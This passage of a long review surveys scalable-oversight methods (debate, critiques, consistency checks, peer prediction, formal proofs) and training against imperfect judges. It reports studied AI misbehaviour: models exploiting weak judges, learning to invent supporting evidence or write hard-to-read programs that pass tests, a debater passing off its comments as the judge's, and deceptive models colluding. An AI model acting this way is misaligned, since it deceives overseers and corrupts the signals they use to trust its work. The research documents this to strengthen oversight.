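| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
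| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate beat open consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. But on mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. Debate looked better than consultancy there because the proposer's defence in consultancy made the judge perform worse. Developers should compare debate with the judge working alone as well as with consultancy.

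A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject about equally often, so debate could raise the score without improving discrimination. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions approved. In the three pairs that had originally gained, balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points. The gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate therefore widened by 26 to 29 points, so the objection doesn't explain the result.

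A single critique accounted for the whole benefit. In the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Extra computing didn't explain the gain on the programming problems, since adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap. Rebuttals could still matter when a developer uses debate for training, which this experiment didn't test.

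### Whether the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

To test the second condition, they reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. In both pairs that didn't gain, the critic was also no better than the judge. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, these five pairs can't show how much each condition matters.

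A judge that works through a problem doesn't necessarily reach an independent verdict. In the June update, the stronger Qwen judge's recall (the share of a given kind of solution that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's verdict.

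In the three critic-judge pairs where critiques raised the judge's score, the judge scored within three points of the critic. If a judge adds so little, the developer could use the critic's verdicts directly. The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may have missed many of the same errors. A critic from another family might help more, but the published comparisons don't test this.

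These critics could agree with the proposer and had no incentive to mislead the judge. The results therefore show how well a judge can use an honest second opinion, which is easier than deciding between an honest debater and a skilled liar.

### When a few checks make things worse

Giving judges a way to check facts can backfire if they can check only a few. In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three fictional worlds. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world. The judge didn't, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims.

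| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, dishonest side wins | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, dishonest side wins | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Some of the new errors came from badly worded checks. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the model answered no, which made a true statement look false. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's conclusion. This mistake was more common with the smaller judge.

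When the larger judge could make 20 checks, the dishonest side won none of 39 debates. That sample is too small to show that 20 checks are better than none, but it suggests that the problem was too few checks rather than checking itself. An answer of "not mentioned" must also be clearly different from "false".

### Letting the AIs resolve their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the AI systems work towards agreement. In each turn, both look for the *crux*, the specific point that explains their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge sees the discussion once the systems agree, or after five turns if they don't.

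The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, two pairs of AI consultants and two weaker AI judges. On each question, the two consultants initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

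Picking one of the two consultants' answers at random would give the right answer 50% of the time. Debate therefore left these judges at chance on average, though that was much better than the 19.6% they scored alone.

Disagreement resolution did better largely because it left the judge little to decide. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the consultants persuaded each other of the right answer. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often settled on the wrong one. Judges were right only about 38% of the time after these discussions, although Claude's initial answers were right 64% of the time.

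The method also assumes honest consultants. If both want the judge to accept the same false answer, they can agree on it. For a judge at chance, the initial disagreement may be the most useful warning, so developers should record both answers before the discussion begins. Jiang and colleagues found that stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn from the conflicting arguments.

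### What the judges could check

Many of these differences make sense given what the judge could check. In the hidden-text experiments, debaters could provide evidence that judges didn't otherwise have. In the science debates, they could mention facts that people recognised, such as Concorde's commercial service. On programming problems, a critic could offer a test case that a capable judge could work through to see that the program failed.

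The judges in the detective debates had much less information. They saw only the facts that each side had chosen to emphasise, so they couldn't look for a clue that neither side had mentioned. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, the judges could read the arguments but lacked the specialist knowledge that many questions required. Accuracy was close to chance in both experiments.

Judges sometimes do well without outside checks. In the fictional-world debates, the larger judge rejected the dishonest side 98% of the time before asking questions. In a published example, both debaters accepted that a blockade had led one country to produce more iron than it had produced bronze before, and the dishonest debater had to argue that this hadn't strengthened the country's economy. A judge can evaluate that kind of reasoning without seeing the source. But debaters who are better at lying might dispute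 the facts themselves, or agree only on facts that favour the false side.

### An audit before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether their two conditions hold before relying on debate. A developer can check them with the planted-flaw test described earlier for AI help, comparing the results of the judge alone, the critic alone, and the judge with one critique.

If the results are promising, the developer can then test a full debate, with the speakers in both orders.

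| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The critic discriminates no better than the judge alone | Try another critic, preferably from a different model family |
| The judge does no better with a critique than the critic does alone | Use the critic's verdicts, and have judges check a separate sample without seeing them |
| The judge does better with a critique than either does alone | Use one critique |
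| Rebuttals improve discrimination further | Use a full debate |

Here too, studies should report the judge's accuracy separately for the outputs on which the critic is wrong. If the critic is right 85% of the time, a test with 1,330 outputs will include about 200 of its errors. That is enough to estimate the judge's accuracy on them to within about seven percentage points, provided the verdicts are independent.

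An honest critic may make too few serious errors to show how easily a critic could mislead the judge. The developer can therefore instruct a critic to defend flawed outputs and attack sound ones as persuasively as possible. If judges accept these misleading critiques as often as accurate ones, their verdicts depend on the critic's honesty and so can't be used to test it.

With human judges, the developer should record each person's answer before and after the critique or debate. A rise in accuracy from 40% to 50% may only mean that people have stopped believing something false and started guessing. The developer can check by comparing the share of people who were wrong at first and switched to the right answer with the share who were right at first and switched to the wrong one.

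## Consistency checks that do not require knowing the answer

Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance of not becoming law. These add up to 115%, so at least one forecast is wrong. A judge who knows nothing about politics can see this without knowing which forecast is wrong or what the right one would be.

A consistency check like this one requires the judge to confirm that the questions are related in the right way, for instance that one is the negation of the other, but not to evaluate any claim in the outputs.

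*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines a check as a pair of relations, P and Q, such that whenever inputs satisfy P, the correct answers to them must satisfy Q. The tester looks for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's answers violate Q. A single violation proves that the model made a mistake, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that it made none.

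Fluri and colleagues tested consistency checks on chess engines, which play so well that no human can say whether they have evaluated a position correctly. But any beginner can recognise a rotated board, and rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, so an engine should give both versions the same score. The researchers gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 pawnless positions along with rotated and mirrored copies. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its scores for the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after Black played the move the engine recommended.

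A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random inputs can be misleading. Language models did worse than the chess engine. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to their record.

### Building and scoring a test

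Most later work has used forecasts, because probability theory provides many relations that consistent forecasts must satisfy, and nobody knows the outcomes yet. The table shows the most common relations.

| Relation | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A: the bill passes | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% |
| Rewording | A: the bill passes; B: parliament approves the bill | P(A) = P(B) |
| Monotonicity | A: she wins by at least 5%; B: she wins by at least 1% | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
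| Partition | A, B, C: the Reds, the Blues or another party wins | P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 100% |
| Conditional probability | A: the bill passes; B: a court upholds it | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) started with questions from prediction markets and news articles and had GPT-4o write related ones. A model discarded combinations of questions that had little connection, such as the value of SpaceX and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and checked that each remaining set had the required relation. The forecaster then answered every question separately.

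A human judge is most useful for checking the logical relation between the statements in a set, because a mislabelled set causes false alarms. For example, "Smith wins" and "Jones wins" are not negations if a third candidate is running, so a correct pair of forecasts could add up to 80% rather than 100%.

The researchers scored each violation by how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the forecaster. In the example of the bill, the model's forecasts imply a fair price of 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the model both tickets collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whether or not the bill passes, for a sure profit of 15 cents. Such a combination of bets is called a *Dutch book*.

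Paleka and colleagues used a version of this profit that gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the score is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what forecasts of 50% and 60% would get. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057, since the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to a bettor than that between 50% and 60%. The forecasts for the bill score 0.023. With the threshold at 0.01, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on the market questions.

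### Consistency and accuracy

To find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on eight language models on questions with known outcomes. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Violations of the conditional relation correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. With so few models and ten kinds of check, some of these correlations are probably due to chance. More capable models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

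A forecaster can satisfy some relations without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten relations in that experiment, including negation, rewording and monotonicity. It violates the conditional relation, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A test set should therefore include relations that a constant answer violates.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 more recent models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, all about how much a stock would rise or fall the next day, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranked the models in largely the same order as the guaranteed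 profits did, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

For GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant note to the question could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the most harmful notes gave the user's gut feeling as around 70%, and even mentioning the user's morning coffee made the forecasts less consistent. The contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single query. A developer looking for contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can make its answers consistent without understanding the stock any better.

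Removing contradictions doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two of the relations. The forecasts became more consistent on those relations, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate.

For example, lowering both forecasts for the bill by 7.5 points makes them consistent, at 52.5% and 47.5%. The sum of the two squared errors falls by 0.011 whether or not the bill passes. But if it does pass, the forecast for passing is less accurate than before. The correction guarantees an improvement only on the two questions combined, and the user may have cared about just one of them.

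In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made forecasts more consistent and more accurate by using the reasoning behind them. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered a question and several related ones. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the probabilities. Brier scores improved by 9.3%, and consistency violations fell by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, Brier scores improved by only 2.7%. A language model without special training removed every contradiction but made Brier scores 4% worse.

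The smaller model had learned partly from the real outcomes of past events, so the result doesn't show that a developer can gain accuracy from consistency alone. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites evidence of the reverse effect, from an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although consistency was not a target.

### Checks with a known catch rate

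Nobody can say in advance what share of wrong forecasts a consistency check will catch, but for some computations we can say what share of wrong answers a check will catch. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checkers*, which run after a program has produced an answer. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes how a checker either certifies that the program is correct on that input or declares it faulty. To decide, the checker may rerun the program on modified inputs.

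Sorting is a simple example. A developer can check that the returned list is in order and contains the same items as the original, without verifying the complicated program that sorted it. To check that the items match, *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) suggests turning each item into a number by a fixed rule and comparing the totals for the two lists. The checker can be much simpler than the program, and *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) points out that formally verifying a checker may be feasible even when verifying the program isn't.

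Rūsiņš Freivalds found a particularly efficient test for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose a model claims that the n × n matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The judge picks a column r of n random 0s and 1s, computes A(Br), and compares it with Cr. If C is right, the two always match. For n = 1,000, computing the product in the standard way takes a billion multiplications, while one trial of the test takes at most three million.

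To see how often a wrong product passes, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row j and column k. Fix every entry of r except the k-th. Row j of Dr is then

(a fixed number) + D_jk × r_k.

Since r_k is either 0 or 1, this has two equally likely values, which differ by D_jk. At most one of them can be zero, so a wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. It passes ten independent trials with probability at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The guarantee holds for every wrong answer, including one designed to deceive the judge, as long as the judge picks r after the model commits to C.

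*Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced language-model computations, describes a stronger version. Drawing the entries of r from a larger set of numbers reduces a wrong product's chance of passing to one over the size of that set. But the test saves no work if B is a single column, because checking the product then takes as much work as computing it.

Few real tasks allow a test like this. The task needs an exact definition of a right answer, which a policy memo doesn't have. Checking the answer also has to take much less work than producing it. The hardest requirement is that a single error must show up in a large share of the possible tests. Multiplying by a random column combines all the entries in a row, so one wrong entry among a million affects half of the trials. In most work, an error affects only the part that contains it. For example, a judge can find a false citation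 in a report only by looking up that citation.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the same idea to a person questioning a language model. It builds on *interactive proofs*, procedures from complexity theory in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. In the paper's protocol, the model's explanations can help the judge decide what to check, but only passed checks count as evidence.

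For each check, the developer needs two numbers. One is q, the highest probability that a false claim passes when the judge carries out the check correctly. The other is c, the lowest probability that the judge does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The judge multiplies these limits together after each passed check, accepts the claim once the product falls to 5%, and rejects it at the first failure. Zhang and colleagues proved that a false claim then has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. If the judge can't be relied on to carry out the checks, c is zero and the limit is 1, so passing more checks never lowers the product.

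In one example, the judge checks a product of two 20 × 20 matrices with five trials of Freivalds' algorithm and carries out each trial correctly about 99% of the time. The judge then accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact check, but it is harder, and the judge would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. That raises the limit on false acceptance to 6.2%, above the 5% target. These reliability figures are the researchers' assumptions, since nobody has tested the protocol with people.

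A conference schedule is much harder to check this way. Suppose a model claims that a schedule has no conflicts, which means it meets 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If the schedule violates only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that one. With a judge who carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 random checks to meet the 5% target. The judge is practically certain to make a mistake in that many checks, so there is no useful guarantee that a sound schedule would be accepted. It would be better to check all 100 requirements once each.

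If the judge also follows up on suspicious entries, the guarantee still holds as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. The follow-up questions don't count toward the guarantee, so if only one check in five is random, the number of checks needed rises to 1,663.

The researchers also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without checks of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 performed well above chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones without any change. With the same procedure on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

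### Agreement between models

A developer can also give several models the same question and compare their answers. Agreement is weak evidence if the models tend to make the same errors, as the AI judges described earlier did. It is stronger evidence if the answers come from methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an AI system computed some results twice, using methods that shared no machinery. The researchers also tested new methods on solved problems first, which exposed a faulty library routine and a sign error. When a computation might succeed for the wrong reason, they ran a variant that should fail.

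*Peer prediction* uses a different reward from simple agreement. It was developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, where an employer wants honest answers but can't check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, both before and after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source's reward is

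ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If reading the source raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source's score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the estimate falls to 10% instead, the score is about -0.7. The expert only needs to know how much one answer reveals about another, not which answer is right.

In theory, honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected reward. The proof assumes all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for models whose beliefs differ, but it requires a large and varied pool of participants and experts.

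The reward is for reporting beliefs honestly, whether or not they are true, so models that share a misconception have no incentive to correct it. A dishonest equilibrium can also earn the same reward. If every participant gave the opposite of its real answer to yes-or-no questions, and the expert expected this, each answer would be just as useful for predicting the others. Karger and colleagues found the same ambiguity in crowds of workers, and here too a developer needs some known answers to resolve it.

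In the main training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The researchers first trained a model on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost in the first. Training on direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

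Other results depended heavily on the choice of models. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on between 44% and 81% of questions, where 50% is chance. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. A developer would then have to assume that the choice also suits tasks without known answers.

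Collusion is a further problem. When the expert had 7 billion parameters and at least two of the four participants were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. If all the participants are copies of one model, as they may well be in practice, a developer can't assume that the deceptive ones will be in the minority.

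### Formal proofs

The strongest check available is a formal proof checker such as Lean. The model writes its proof in a precise language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) divides the work into a statistical step, in which the AI proposes a proof, and a deductive step, in which the checker accepts or rejects it. The result doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof, so a lucky guess and a deliberate attempt to deceive are checked in the same way. If the checker rejects a proof, the statement may still be true.

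Similar methods exist for software. With *proof-carrying code*, which *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* also describes, the supplier of an untrusted program attaches a proof that it meets its specification, and the user only has to check the proof. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out the more modest goal of guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular numerical result without proving that the program is correct in general.

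People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the original claim. For example, a checker will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist. A theorem about an AI system could be just as empty if its assumptions contradict each other, and the contradiction is much harder to notice when the assumptions run to several pages. Notation can also mislead people. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers.

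With a proof checker, the judge has to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, not the whole proof. But a judge who is at chance on those could still approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A developer can measure this by changing one condition in a faithful statement and seeing whether judges notice. It also helps to have the checker confirm simple facts that should follow from the definitions, or to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. A theorem about even primes greater than 2 would fail the second test, because no such primes exist.

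### Coherent falsehoods

A consistency check can't detect a falsehood that fits with everything else the model says. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts are absurd, but no bettor can find a contradiction in them. Andrews makes the same point about decisions. If a model's choices are consistent, some set of beliefs and goals would explain them, but the beliefs and the goals could both be terrible.

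If the questions are related as intended, correct answers never fail a check, so a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may hold for a careless liar, but a capable model could work out what its false story implies and answer every related question accordingly.

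Training a model on the checks makes passing them even less informative, because the model can remove contradictions without removing errors. The simplest such reward goes to the most common answer among several samples from the same model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right. A model that starts by giving one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time ends up always giving the wrong one. In an experiment from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. After training for agreement, it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

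Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that rewarding the majority answer helped only models already specialised in mathematics. Rewarding a model's own certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) avoided this collapse by taking the reward from a second view of the data or from a source separate from the model being trained. In several settings, it performed as well as or better than training on correct answers.

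*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that agreement among repeated answers to one question is a narrower target than coherence across related claims. A model can't satisfy the conditional relation just by repeating itself. Paleka and colleagues still expect that a model trained on such relations could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversary choose the checks the model is most likely to fail.

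A few known answers may help more than more sophisticated checks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. After long training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this drop.

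## Using these designs to train a model

When a judge reviews finished work, a wrong approval lets one bad output through. In training, it also makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs, so a mistake that was rare at first can become common. As that happens, a judge who starts well above chance can end up at or below it.

### The same judge, different outputs

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a judge's error rates stay fixed. In their model of training, the system gives several answers to each prompt, and answers with above-average rewards become more likely. If p is the share of flawed outputs and J is the judge's catch rate minus the false alarm rate, then

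rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, flawed outputs die out. A judge with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40% therefore gets the model to the same place as a perfect judge, only more slowly. When J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and when J is negative, flawed outputs take over. The researchers found the same switch at zero when they trained a small model to write Python and corrupted the verdicts at random.

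Real judges' mistakes aren't random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on software tests that were too lenient but still favoured correct programs. As the theory predicts, wrong programs didn't become more common. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks a developer could have identified beforehand.

J can also change during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's outputs are sound and the judge approves 80% of them. The judge approves 95% of flawed outputs that contain made-up quotations, but only 30% of other flawed outputs. At the start, 1% of flawed outputs contain made-up quotations. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by its approval rate.

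| Round | Outputs approved | Outputs actually sound | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% | 69% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 97% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 81% | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 84% | 76% | 5% | 20% |
| 30 | 90% | 37% | 5% | 20% |

Training works very well for five rounds. By then, most of the remaining flawed outputs contain made-up quotations, and the judge performs at chance on them. Accuracy peaks at about this point, because sound outputs become more common only while the judge approves them more often than flawed ones. The approval rate keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that would see nothing wrong.

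*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a way to predict which of a judge's errors a model will exploit first. The researchers multiplied how often the model produced each kind of bad answer before training by how often the judge approved it. In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited the judge, it started with the error that had the highest product. The researchers had taught the model to produce these bad answers occasionally, because it rarely did so by itself.

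The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. When most answers to a problem fail, one wrongly approved answer stands out and gets a large reward. Tasks the model rarely succeeds at are therefore the most vulnerable to judge hacking, and judges are likely to struggle with many of them too.

### People judging before and after training

The best-known experiment with human judges is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's answers from before and after it was trained. Readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer to a question about a long story was right. Students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

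The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judges. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments from this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Catch rate, before → after | Verdicts correct, before → after |
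|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 59% → 35% | 57% → 42% |
| Stories, general reward model | 53% → 30% | 59% → 52% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 70% → 52% | 69% → 54% |

People's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. About half of the story answers were right, so the readers in the first row had probably gone from above chance to below it. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tried.

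The story experiments have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but had almost no way to reward a correct answer.

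They reran the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human study or retest the other two settings, though the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would try to give the model and the judge the information they need. They are more useful for showing what a model learns when its reward carries almost no information about correctness. It can still learn to be persuasive, which may make its wrong answers harder to reject even for people who have the story.

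### What sets the pace

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems against different AI judges, which saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and answered 33% of held-out problems correctly before training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially rejected 20% of correct solutions.

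| Judge | AUROC at the start | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate, steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 84% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 74% | 14% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 55% | 9% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 57% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 55% | 1% | 9% |

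Better judges generally held up longer, but three judges with nearly the same initial AUROC ended with catch rates between 11% and 24%. A judge's score before training therefore only roughly predicts how well it will do during training. Many of the wrong answers the judges missed looked like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

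No combination of model and judge raised held-out accuracy by more than four points. The smaller model's results provide little evidence about the judges, because training it on the true answers produced no detectable gain either. The larger model gained 5.4 points when trained on the true answers but showed no clear improvement with any judge.

Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the model. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead started letting through many more wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge with a smaller lead. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but 12 combinations are too few to be sure. Only one of the judges was smaller than the model it judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

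### Training with an opponent

A critic could help by pointing out errors that the judge would otherwise reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used competition mathematics problems, about two-thirds of which the judge could solve itself. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her. Training updated the model in both roles but left the judge unchanged.

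| Training | Highest held-out accuracy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by training on verdicts instead of true answers. The two-point gain is modest, and the stability matters more because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch went to Alice's solutions.

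Without a critic, Alice learned to pass off her own comments as the judge's. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took mathematical shortcuts.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words. Alice hacked this judge sooner. A critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. Preliminary tests with the normal judge had found no benefit from the reply. The weakened judge was both less able and further behind the model, so this result fits either of the explanations Wang compared.

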